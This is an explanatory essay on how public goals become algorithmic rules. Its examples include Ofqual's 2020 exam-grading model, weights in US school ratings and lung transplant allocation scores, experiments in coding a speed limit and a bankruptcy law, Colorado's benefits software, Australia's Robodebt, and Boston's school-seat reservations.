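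A student's own achievement entered this calculation almost entirely through the ranking. If nobody at a school had earned an A* in a subject in recent years and the school's intake had not changed, the formula predicted no A* there. Even the best student the school had ever taught could then get one only through the final national adjustment. Ofqual also considered crediting schools for improving results but decided against it because few schools improve steadily. In 2015 and 2016, only 0.8 percent of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national change in both years. This reasoning was statistically sound, but it meant that students at the few steadily improving schools got no credit for the improvement.

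When a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the model gave more weight to teachers' grades because there were too few past results to support a prediction. Teachers' grades were usually generous, so students' chances of keeping theirs depended partly on how many classmates took the subject.

Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But Ofqual assumed in this comparison that schools had ranked their students correctly, and a one-grade error matters a great deal to a student whose university place depends on that grade. The same measure makes the final outcome look mild, because 96.4 percent of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's.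 On results day, the press reported that the model had lowered nearly 40 percent of teachers' A-level grades. The two figures are compatible because most of the reductions were by a single grade.

On 13 August, the day A-level students got their results, Williamson (2020) recalled in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* that his overriding priority had been for students to receive grades that reflected the work they had put in. The formula's only information about that work was the teachers' rankings. Students protested that they had lost grades because of how earlier students at their schools had performed. *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, a government guidance page, records the decision on 17 August to award the grades that schools had proposed. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students kept the calculated grade if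 it was higher.

The model worked as Ofqual had designed it to, reproducing past distributions while treating schools consistently, so its failure was not due to a programming error. School history was a reasonable proxy for a whole year group's results but always a poor one for an individual student's work. When the government had to choose between the two requests in the March letter, it kept the schools' judgements and gave up the distribution.

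The law that governs Ofqual also left it room to choose which objective to put first. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, Stacey (2020) announced that for 2021 the regulator would put its statutory objective of promoting public confidence above that of securing standards. She called the step unprecedented and justified it by the disruption and lost learning the pandemic had caused.

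### A broadcaster's public mission

Exams produce grades that a model can try to predict, but a public broadcaster's mission has no ready-made number. *Democratic Algorithms* (Poechhacker, 2024) describes a German broadcaster that wanted its new video website to recommend programmes in a way that fitted its legal duties. Poechhacker worked in the project as a sociologist from spring 2016 to summer 2017, attending meetings and following the team's online discussions.

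German public broadcasters have to offer a broad, neutral and objective selection of information. The project proposal restated this as objectivity and neutrality of coverage, diversity of opinions and balance. Recommendation software usually picks videos by similarity, for example to what a viewer has already watched. Poechhacker points out that this is the opposite of what the law requires. Better data would only have helped such a system match similar videos more accurately.

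The project team did much of the work of giving the legal terms a technical meaning. A mathematician and computer scientist was responsible for the recommendation algorithms, online editors shared their knowledge of the organization at regular meetings, and the developers divided the work into tasks of about a week. Poechhacker argues that engineers in such projects draw on general techniques from computer science and have to restate the local problem until one of those techniques fits. The available methods could therefore reshape the goal, as the available data had at CarCorp.

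In Poechhacker's account, the developers tried to put into code the duty to give viewers diverse information. Diversity can be measured in several ways. A programmer could count topics, regions or political viewpoints, and could look for variety within one list of suggestions or over a month of viewing. The system might also offer a diverse selection while people watch only a narrow part of it. For any of these measures, software can count only the categories that staff have recorded for each programme. Poechhacker's research took him to the video archive and the planning system where such descriptions originate.

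Neutrality and objectivity are even harder to measure than diversity, because they depend on how a programme treats its subject rather than how it differs from other programmes in a list. If the code measures only diversity, the system can score well on the broadcaster's mission while recommending a varied selection of slanted reports. The recommender would not check for slant, though editors could still guard against it when they commission programmes.

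Poechhacker finds that the algorithm had to work technically, fit the organization and meet a legal demand, and that reconciling these requirements was one of the project's main difficulties. He studied only one team. He got close to decisions that outsiders rarely see, but he was not a detached observer, because he also proposed solutions to the team.

### What automation adds

Every administration uses proxies. An exam grade is a proxy for what a student knows, and police forces counted arrests long before they had computers. If editors had chosen the German broadcaster's recommendations, they too would have needed a working idea of diversity. On this view, the trouble in all these cases comes from measurement rather than automation.

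Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate two things people mean when they call a decision arbitrary. One is inconsistency, where similar people get different results. The other is the lack of a good reason for the rule, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software can fix inconsistency, but if it applied the coach's rule perfectly every time, there would still be no good reason for the rule.

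Automating a bad proxy spreads its errors more widely. A teacher who grades too generously affects one class, while an error in a national grading formula affects every school it covers. But applying one formula uniformly makes errors easier to find and correct. Obermeyer and colleagues could change an algorithm's label and see at once who would gain, which nobody can do with the habits of thousands of doctors.

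Systems that learn from data also follow the proxy more closely than people do. An admissions committee that looks at grades can still give weight to hardship or unusual talent. Once officials train a model to predict grades, the data determine the weight of each fact about an applicant, based only on how much it helps to predict grades. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that this serves the goal better than deliberation if the target captures the goal. If it doesn't, the model will pursue the wrong thing more effectively than the committee did.

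People also lose some chances to object, because software uses only the information its designers planned for. But ministers can impose the same restriction themselves. In his March letter, Williamson wanted appeals to focus on whether the process had used the right data and applied the method correctly. A student who thought her school's past results were the wrong thing to measure would have had no ground for appeal.

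Officials can test a proxy before they rely on it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda, calls for standard ways to check whether a target is valid. One of the simpler checks is whether the target predicts other outcomes that should go with it. The housing office could see whether applicants with high need scores later have more evictions or hospital stays than those with low ones. It would first have to decide that evictions and hospital stays are signs of the need voters had in mind. If it then used both measures alongside rent and crowding, it would also have to decide how much each should count.

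## Turning stated priorities into numerical weights

After the housing office has chosen its measures, it still has to decide how much of one makes up for how much of another. Suppose the town's ballot had given more guidance and said that "need shall count for more than time waited". The office scores each household by this formula:

score = w × need + (1 − w) × waiting

Need and waiting time are both scored from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on need. Two households compete for the last flat. Household A has a need score of 0.9 and has waited two years, while Household B has a need score of 0.6 and has waited eight. The office gives a full score for a wait of ten years, so A gets 0.2 for waiting and B gets 0.8.

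| Weight on need | Score of A | Score of B | Who gets the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.68 | B |
| Two thirds | 0.667 | 0.667 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.66 | A |

Any weight above 0.5 is consistent with the ballot result. But a programmer who sets the weight at 0.6 instead of 0.7 puts B's family ahead of A's, and the voters' instruction gives her no reason to prefer either number.

### The scale behind the weight

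Now suppose the office gives a full score only for a wait of twenty years. The waiting scores halve, to 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. At a weight of 0.6, A now wins by 0.58 to 0.52, although the weight hasn't changed. On this scale A wins at every weight above one half, so the ballot's wording is enough to decide the case, which it wasn't on the shorter scale.

A weight means little until someone fixes the scale, because the two together set the exchange rate between the goals. With weights of 0.6 for need and 0.4 for waiting, a tenth of a point of need offsets 0.15 points of waiting, which is eighteen months on the ten-year scale and three years on the twenty-year scale. Voters could settle the exchange rate by saying how many months of waiting should offset a given difference in need, but not by approving "60 percent for need."

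The office could also score waiting time relative to the other applicants, giving 1 to whoever has waited longest. Suppose the longest wait is ten years and the weight is 0.6, so B is ahead. Then someone who has waited twenty years but hardly needs a flat joins the queue. Everyone else's waiting score halves, so A overtakes B and gets the flat, even though neither family's circumstances have changed and the newcomer has no chance of getting it.

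### Sums, rankings and limits

A weighted sum applies the same exchange rate between need and waiting time to every household. The office could instead rank the goals strictly, so that waiting time only breaks ties in need. Household A would then get the flat, but a household with a need of 0.61 that applied yesterday would also come ahead of B, which has waited eight years. A weighted sum gives the same order as a strict ranking if the weight on need is large enough.

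The data scientist Cathy O'Neil objects to such hidden weights in *How do you quantify morality?* (mathbabe, 2016). One of her examples is a Los Angeles program for finding victims of child abuse, which can lead officials to take a child from parents who would never have hurt her, or to leave a child with parents who do. O'Neil thinks designers have to decide how bad one mistake is relative to the other, and that people who argue as if only one of the harms were real implicitly set this ratio at zero or infinity.

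Strict rankings also depend on the scale, because a coarser first measure produces more ties that the second must break. If caseworkers record need only as high, medium or low, A and B may both count as high, and B then gets the flat because B has waited longer.

The third option is a constraint. The town might require that at least 20 of the 100 flats go to households that have waited five years or more, and let the office fill the rest by need. Suppose the twentieth long-waiting household has a need of 0.5, and the neediest household that misses out because of the rule has a need of 0.8. Raising the minimum from 19 flats to 20 then reduces the total need met by 0.3 points. Economists call this reduction the constraint's *shadow price*. The office could get much the same list of tenants without the constraint by adding slightly more than 0.3 points to the score of every long-waiting household.

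So the quota gives waiting a weight even though nobody wrote one down, and that weight changes with the applicants. In a year when many long-waiting households are in desperate need, they would fill 20 flats without the quota, so the weight is zero. In another year it could be 0.6. With a fixed bonus, the weight stays the same and the number of flats that go to long-waiting households varies.

Some people would reject this view of limits. Aaron Lercher, a reader who replied to O'Neil's post, pointed out that people normally think rights rule out trade-offs, which is why most would not kill one person to save five with his organs. Someone who defends a limit as a right can accept that keeping it means giving up other things, and still refuse to relax it for that reason. That defence suits a ban on torture better than a quota of 20 flats. Nobody has a right to a minimum of 20 rather than 19,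 so the town has good reason to consider what it gives up for the last flat.

### School ratings in the United States

The US Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires states to rate their schools and to give academic indicators priority over broader measures. The academic indicators include test results, graduation rates and the progress of pupils who are learning English. States must also use at least one broader measure of "school quality or student success", such as attendance. According to the Center for American Progress' *Making the Grade* (2016), the academic indicators must have "substantial weight" and, together, "much greater weight" than the broader measures. The states decide how much each indicator counts (Education Week, 2015).

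NCES's *State-level accountability and reporting on Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA) plans*, a federal table of the position in 2018, lists these weights for Alabama:

| Indicator | Elementary and middle schools | High schools |
|---|---|---|
| Student achievement | 40% | 20% |
| Student growth | 40% | 25% |
| Graduation rates | – | 30% |
| Progress in English | 5% | 5% |
| Attendance | 15% | 10% |
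| Readiness for college or a career | – | 10% |

Alabama interpreted "much greater" weight as a split of 85 to 15 for younger pupils and 80 to 20 for older ones, if attendance and readiness are counted as the broader measures. These splits were fairly typical, since the Center for American Progress found that broader measures averaged around 20 percent of school ratings in the first 17 state plans.

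States agreed less on what "substantial" meant. Alabama gave progress in English a weight of 5 percent in its elementary and middle schools and attendance 15 percent. Alaska gave progress in English 15 percent and attendance 10 percent. A school with good progress among its English learners but poor attendance would therefore get more credit in Alaska than in Alabama, even though both states were applying the same federal wording.

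Congress may have intended to leave the weights to state officials, who answer to their own voters. But the statute tells parents little about what the weights will be, and even the published weights can mislead them about how much each measure matters. Suppose attendance in a state's schools runs from 90 to 96 percent, while achievement scores run from 20 to 90. With Alabama's weights for younger pupils, attendance can separate two schools by at most 0.9 points, while achievement can separate them by 28. If officials rescale attendance so that the worst school gets 0 and the best gets 100, attendance can separate them by 15 points. The published weight for attendance is 15 percent in both cases, and both methods seem to comply with the law.

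Congress has not supplied more exact numbers since. In October 2025, the education research organization WestEd (2025) said it was unclear when or whether Congress would take up the law again.

### Asking politicians for their weights

If legislators don't give numerical weights for their priorities, someone could ask them for the numbers. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, spent years on this idea and returned to it in his Nobel lecture, *From Utopian Theory to Practical Applications* (1970). He wanted economists to work out a government's *preference function*, a formula that scores possible states of the economy by quantities such as employment and consumption.

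Frisch proposed to derive the weights largely by interviewing politicians. An economist first drafts an objective function from what she knows of a politician's views. She then asks him to choose between hypothetical packages, for example one with more employment and another with a better trade balance, and adjusts the function to fit his answers. Next she calculates the best plan the economy allows and takes it back to him. If he dislikes the plan, the function must be wrong somewhere, so she revises it and calculates again.

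The two households show why Frisch's choices between packages are better than a direct question. If a councillor says that need is "twice as important" as waiting, the weight on need is two thirds. On the ten-year scale, this means that two years of waiting offset a tenth of a point of need. On the twenty-year scale, four years are needed. She probably had neither trade-off in mind. Suppose the office instead asks which family should get the flat, and she picks B. On the ten-year scale, her weight on need must be below two thirds. If she would have picked A had A waited four years rather than two, the weight must also be above 0.57. These two answers narrow the weight to a small range without requiring her to think about a formula.

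One objection to such interviews is that people may not have stable weights. A councillor who picks B after reading about eight years in a damp room might pick A after reading about A's children. Evidence on this comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver donated food. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the charity's donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would match donations with organizations. For every donation, the models ranked the possible recipients and a voting rule combined the rankings.

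Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs. In tests on past data, the combined algorithm spread donations more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers without losing efficiency. But Lee and colleagues concluded that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed. If so, whoever writes the questions has some power over the weights. Frisch's last step offers partial protection, because the politician judges an actual plan and can reject it. He may still accept the first plan that looks tolerable, and the economist chooses which plan that is.

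The other objection is that politicians gain from not answering. A minister who puts a number on jobs relative to prices tells every group how much its interests count, and gives opponents a figure to quote when things go badly. She may also need support from colleagues who would accept the word "priority" but not any particular number, as in the agreements on wording that Sunstein described. Private interviews would avoid these problems, but the public could not then debate the weights.

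### A score for donor lungs

American transplant medicine has chosen weights more openly than most public programs, though it asked patients and professionals rather than politicians. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating donated organs under a 1984 statute and a federal regulation, which require it to rank patients by medical urgency, make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants, promote patients' access to transplants, attend to the needs of children and place organs efficiently. When lungs become available, the choice of recipient often depends on which of these aims takes priority.

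Until 2023, the network allocated lungs by a form of strict ranking. It sorted candidates into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked individuals only within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) gives the example of a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor, with a blood type compatible but not identical to the donor's. However urgent her case, she could not rank above a candidate 249 nautical miles away with the donor's exact blood type.

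Researchers calculated the weights that would most closely reproduce the old order for adult donors. Proximity accounted for 81 percent of the total weight, and medical priority, which combined urgency with expected survival after a transplant, for only 10 percent. Until then, nobody had examined the weights implicit in the network's system.

The network's Lung Transplantation Committee replaced the classes with a weighted sum of nine attributes, which gives each candidate up to 100 points. To find the weights, it first ran a public exercise in which participants compared attributes two at a time and a standard method turned their comparisons into percentages. The network publicized the exercise through its website, professional societies and patient groups, and 196 people volunteered. Many had a professional or personal stake in transplants, so the volunteers' answers don't represent public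 opinion. Efficiency ranked low overall but higher among people associated with the organizations that recover organs.

Participants gave urgency and survival after transplant about a quarter of the weight each, being under 18 about 20 percent and efficiency 10 percent, and the committee adopted these as the official weights. Elsewhere the committee used its own judgment. Participants favoured about 12 percent for people who had once donated an organ, but the committee gave them 5 percent. It reasoned that such candidates are extremely rare and that a higher weight would take points from other factors. The second reason is weak, because reducing all the other weights in proportion would not change the order of any two candidates who had never donated.

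The weight for biology was harder to settle. Some patients can accept few donors' lungs because of their blood type, height or antibodies. Miller and Alcorn report that participants gave these factors about 40 percent, but that can't be right if the other figures are, because the total would be far above 100. The committee chose 15 percent, divided equally among the three. An MIT analysis had indicated that giving blood type alone more than 10 percent could overcompensate and leave patients with easier-to-match blood types worse off.

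Simulations helped with other choices. In a model of the old system, 435 people died on the waiting list, compared with 260 under the weights the committee eventually chose. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after transplant would have reduced the number to 231, but Miller and Alcorn report that equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplants. As in Frisch's procedure, the committee saw the results of several sets of weights before it settled on one. The policy took effect in March 2023.

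The committee also chose the scales. For urgency, it used a curve on which each lost day adds more points as death comes closer. It reasoned that one day is a quarter of the remaining time for someone who can wait four days, but a hundredth for someone who can wait a hundred.

The shape of the curve greatly affects how patients rank. A sixteen-year-old who could survive the next year without a transplant gets 20 points for her age and none for urgency. An adult who differs from her only in age and urgency therefore needs 20 urgency points to tie with her. Under the formula in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), he gets 20 points when he can expect to live about 24 more days without a transplant. On a linear scale with the same weights, he would get them at 73 days.

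### Raising the price of distance

In 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that more organs were going to patients out of the official order. For lungs, the rise coincided with the new score. The network's board responded in November 2025 with an emergency change meant to keep lungs closer to the donor and simplify allocation. The change has been in effect since 7 May 2026.

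| Attribute | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Previous organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Because the board cut all the other weights in the same proportion, urgency still counts as much relative to age or blood type as it did before. Only the relative weight of distance has changed, and the effect is much larger than the table shows because the board also replaced the distance scale. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points fewer than one 400 miles away. The difference is now 9 points. It would have been about 1.9 if the board had raised only the weight and kept the old scale. The new formula also gives 9 points for urgency to a candidate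 who can expect to live about 100 more days.

The board voted for the change by 30 to 2. According to the minutes from OPTN (2025), members of the Lung Transplantation Committee unanimously expressed discomfort with changing the score while out-of-order allocation was already falling. They still voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, for this version if the board decided it had to act immediately. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), which is campaigning against the change, describes this as a unanimous vote against it, which overstates what the minutes record.

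Estimates of the harm are uncertain. In the 2021 simulations, raising the efficiency weight from 10 to 15 percent increased waiting-list deaths from 260 to 269 and cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles, but those simulations used the old scale. In 2025 the committee had little time for modelling. It found that deaths rose with weights above 15 percent, and that its chosen combination avoided most of the harm to children and patients with blood type O, though short patients remained vulnerable. A later study from the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, reported in RT Magazine, found that patients with blood type O lose more priority when distance counts for more.

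Publishing the weights gave people specific numbers to dispute. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* in May 2026, patients and surgeons asked the board to return the five points it had moved to efficiency. The board had used an emergency procedure that puts public comment after the decision. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

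The network had planned similar scores for other organs, but these are on hold. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) states that the agency directed the network to pause related work until it had dealt with out-of-order allocation. Hearts still go to patients according to six urgency classes. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports on a proposed replacement, a score calculated from five laboratory measurements and the use of four devices. When researchers used this score to re-rank the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts, 67 percent of the actual recipients moved down the list.

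## Turning legal text into program rules

Once the housing office has chosen its measures and weights, a programmer has to turn the town's rules into instructions that cover every applicant. Suppose one rule gives extra points to any household that "spends more than half of its income on rent".

The programmer first needs definitions. Someone has to decide whether a lodger belongs to the household and whether income means pay before or after tax. Rounding comes next. A family with an income of 1,000 a month and a rent of 504 spends 50.4 percent of its income on rent. If the program stores only whole percentages, it records 50, which isn't more than half, and the family loses the points. (Ofqual's exam model also had to round its predicted shares to whole students.)

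Some applicants will leave the income box blank, so the program needs a *default*, the value it uses when an applicant doesn't supply one. If the default is zero, the program treats anyone who skips the question as having no income, and it may stop because it can't divide the rent by zero. An applicant who truthfully reports no income can cause the same failure.

The order of the calculation also matters. A seasonal worker earns 2,400 a month for half the year and 600 a month for the other half, and her rent is always 700. Rent takes 29 percent of her income in the good months and 117 percent in the bad ones, an average of 73 percent. Over the whole year, she pays 8,400 out of 18,000, or 47 percent. The rule's wording allows either method, but she gets the points only if the program averages the monthly percentages instead of adding up the year first.

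Exceptions are hardest to supply because the programmer has to foresee them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. The system had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A caseworker free to use her own judgment would have seen that the answer was misleading, but the software could use only the facts it had fields for.

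Officials who work with paper forms can fill such gaps one case at a time, but a programmer has to fill them in advance. If she overlooks one, the program will still produce a result when the case arises, and the applicant will have to accept it.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit looks like an easy law to automate, since enforcing it only requires comparing two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), 52 programmers each wrote a program that counted speeding violations and issued tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that they were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks. They all used the same speeds, taken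 from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the same hand-made but realistic list of speed limits.

The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. For the same commute, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every speed reading above the limit.

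Suppose a car's computer records its speed every second, and the driver does 58 miles an hour in a 55 zone for two minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 120 tickets, or 1,200 if the computer records ten speeds a second. A program that treats uninterrupted speeding as a single offence issues one ticket, or two if the driver slows to 55 for a second halfway through. If the programmer allows a tolerance of five miles an hour, neither program issues a ticket.

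Part of the spread came from the researchers' instructions, and an agency could remove that part by choosing between the letter and the intent of the law. The specification also made the programs more alike, though some differences remained. The programmers were students who had no police force or legislator to answer their questions. But an agency can only answer the questions that programmers think to ask. They might not ask about the number of readings per second, which looks like a technical detail but could multiply a driver's fines by ten in this study.

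The experiment also raised the harder question of whether the posted speed limit was the one lawmakers intended. Police officers usually let drivers exceed it by five or ten miles an hour. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that lawmakers wrote many laws with such leniency in mind. If so, a legislature that sets a limit of 55 expects people to drive at about 60, and a program that enforces 55 exactly makes the law stricter without a vote. A program with a built-in tolerance departs from the text instead, so the programmer makes policy either way.

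One reply is that an officer's leniency is often unfair, because he or she can let one driver go and fine the next for the same speed. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce bias. They still want to preserve some human judgment and inefficiency, so they think an agency that automates one stage, such as detection, should keep people in another, such as the decision to punish. A legislature could also vote for an explicit tolerance above the speed limit. Every driver would then get the same leniency, though drivers might treat the higher figure as the real limit.

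Mökander and Schroeder predicted that people might dislike a machine that applied existing laws in full, and some evidence supports this. Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and that one wanted a secret exemption for herself. In Arlington, Texas, campaigners collected more than 11,000 signatures to put the city's red-light cameras on the ballot in 2015, and 59 percent of voters supported a ban. The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, since people also object to such cameras over privacy or because they suspect the city wants the revenue.

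### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

Legal scholars often advise governments to automate only laws whose meaning is clear, and to put a lawyer on the programming team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested both pieces of advice in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024). They gave 15 teams the same short passage of the US bankruptcy code and up to five hours to write a tool that would tell people whether the passage applied to them. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, mostly advanced students. The other six paired a computer scientist with an experienced law student.

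Bankruptcy can release people from many of their debts. The passage lists some that it normally cannot cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and alimony, and student loans. Student loans can be cancelled if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that the list must be applied separately to each kind of debt a person has, but they use different tests for "undue hardship". Most federal appeals courts use the *Brunner* test, under which a debtor must show that she cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that she has made good-faith efforts to repay. Two of the appeals courts use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances.

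Only two of the 15 tools handled the clear part correctly. A team of two computer scientists wrote one, and a team with a law student wrote the other. Several teams thought that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by enrolling in college. One programmer remarked that this didn't seem right but concluded that it was the correct reading of the text. Other tools stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support, so she never learned whether she might get relief from her student loans.

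The law students mostly understood the passage, but the mistakes arose when they explained it to the computer scientists. Their outlines or flowcharts didn't specify what should happen to someone with two kinds of debt, and the computer scientists followed these documents even when the law students later asked for something different. Half of the law students didn't help test the finished tool. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned roughly how the program worked and wrote the final instructions as a series of if-then statements.

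The teams diverged further on "undue hardship". None of the nine teams without a law student recognized the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six copied it into a question and left users to decide what it meant. Two used a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers, and one ignored the exception and told everyone with student loans that they had to repay them.

All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five resolved it by making the test stricter, because they wanted clear categories a computer could apply. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. One tool asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities. Judges have allowed debtors more than that, including a television or a pet. The sixth student refused to automate the question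 and sent users to a lawyer.

This suggests that coding a law can change policy even when, as with these teams, nobody sets out to be hard on debtors. A vague standard lets a judge be generous in cases nobody foresaw, but a programmer who needs a yes or no looks for a number, and the most convenient number may come from a harsher rule.

The sample is small, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of testing. Professional teams would probably have caught the mistake about several debts by trying the tool on a few imaginary debtors. But they would need someone who knew the right answers, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the study. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tools to decide real cases, while none of the law students were.

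### Writing the law and the code together

These teams had to interpret a text that Congress had already passed, so they couldn't ask anyone to clarify it. *Rules as code* is a movement to produce versions of laws that computers can use, often while officials are still drafting the text. McBride and Diver's *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law* ranks these projects by how much they could affect law itself. In the most modest projects, drafters label the sections of a text so that a computer can find them. In more ambitious ones, software checks draft rules for contradictions, and officials write the legal text and the code in parallel. In the most ambitious, lawmakers write rules in a specialized language from the start, such as RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that people can read and computers can run.

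Parallel drafting would help with the rent rule. A programmer who noticed that the monthly and yearly calculations gave different results could tell the drafter before the council voted, and the council could choose one. It would also help with the bankruptcy passage, where one sentence about people with several debts would have prevented most of the structural mistakes.

Turning legal text into code helps much less with phrases such as "undue hardship", which lawmakers may have left vague on purpose. Drafters who insist on coding every phrase would force a decision that the legislature wanted to leave to judges. The programmer's reading could also become hard to challenge if the code has official status. Without that status, a court can overrule the reading, but users may not know that it is only one interpretation.

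Some private software has gained similar influence without official status. At the presentation of the speed-limit experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden gave the example of TurboTax, which many Americans use to prepare their tax returns. According to Robohub, his view was that the program involves many judgments about tax law and that the tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

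### Programs that broke the law

Colorado introduced new software for public benefits in September 2004. Danielle Citron, a law professor, reported in "Technological Due Process" (2008) that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One rule denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorized. Escher and colleagues cite another of her examples, in which the software asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no statute, regulation or official guidance.

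The count shows how easily programmers can change policy on a large scale. An agency that wanted a new income limit would normally have to propose it in public and invite comments, but Colorado's limit for cancer patients took effect because someone entered it into a computer. The count doesn't measure how much harm the errors did, because one wrong rule may affect thousands of people and another may affect no one.

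Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. The law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight, but the scheme divided annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. If people couldn't show with payslips that their income had been uneven, the government calculated a debt from the average.

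A simplified example shows what this did. Suppose a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. A student works for half the year at 2,000 dollars a fortnight and claims nothing. She then has no work for 13 fortnights and receives 500 dollars in each, or 6,500 in total. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. On that income, the benefit would be 50 dollars a fortnight, or 650 for the 13 fortnights. The program therefore calculates that she owes 5,850 dollars, although she reported everything accurately and received the amount she was legally entitled to.

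Averaging moves her earnings from months when she claimed nothing into months when every extra dollar reduces her benefit. The seasonal worker's rent involved the same kind of choice about when to average, and the town's rule allowed either order. In Australia, the statute had already set the order, so averaging first was unlawful.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, so the scheme was not a programmer's misunderstanding. Escher and colleagues cite research that traced the design to officials' wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money. In 2019, the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averages was invalid. By then it had made unlawful claims against more than 400,000 people.

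### Errors and open choices

In both cases, critics could show that the program was wrong by comparing it with the law. A remedy was slow but possible because the statute provided a standard that didn't depend on what the programmer or minister had wanted. The same test works for the rent rule. A household that spends 50.4 percent of its income on rent spends more than half, so a program that rounds the figure down and refuses the points makes an error, and the household should win an appeal.

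The seasonal worker can't make that argument, because both calculations of her rent burden are consistent with the rule. She can show that another program would have given her the points, but not that this one broke the law, so an appeal limited to whether the office followed its rules would fail. The programmer made a choice that the town left open, and only someone with authority to amend the rule could change it.

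"Undue hardship" falls between these cases. A tool that applies the *Brunner* test follows the courts in most of the United States, but it applies the wrong test in the regions covered by the other two appeals courts. Judges applying either test can still disagree about a particular debtor. But a tool that treats student loans as impossible to cancel contradicts every court, so even a vague phrase can be read unlawfully.

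Ordinary bugs are another kind of problem, because nobody disputes what the program should have done. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* mentions that British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over 20 years because of flawed software. The law was clear, but people trusted the computer's evidence. A legal remedy helps little until someone can show that the program made a mistake.

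Agencies can look for errors by running a program on test cases with known answers. This does not work where the legal text leaves a choice open, because there is no known answer to compare against. An agency can instead run several lawful versions of the program on the same applicants and see who gains and who loses. The choice hardly matters if the results barely differ, but if they differ a lot, it is a policy decision that the agency should refer back to whoever wrote the rule.

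### Boston's reserved school places

Boston had to make an open choice of this kind when it assigned pupils to public schools. Families ranked schools, and a lottery helped decide who got the popular ones. In 1999 the city compromised between people who wanted neighbourhood schools and people who wanted children to have an equal chance at schools across the city. Children within walking distance would have priority for half of each school's seats, and the other half would be open to everyone.

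Suppose a school has four seats and reserves two for nearby pupils. Eight children apply. W1 to W4 live nearby, N1 to N4 live further away, and the lottery puts them in the order W1, N1, W2, N2, W3, N3, W4, N4.

| Rule | Who gets a seat | Nearby pupils |
|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | W1, N1, W2, N2 | 2 |
| Reserved seats first | W1, W2, then N1, N2 | 2 |
| Open seats first | W1, N1, then W2, W3 | 3 |

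The order matters here for the same reason it did for the flats in Harbour. If the program fills the reserved seats first, they go to W1 and W2, who would have got in without them, so the reservation has no effect. If it fills the open seats first, W1 takes one, and the reserved seats go to W2 and W3.

Boston's software filled the reserved seats first. The economists Umut Dur, Scott Duke Kominers, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez used the school system's data to compare its assignments with those that other rules would have produced. They found that the compromise gave nearly the same results as a system with no priority for nearby children, even though both sides in the city had argued about that priority for years.

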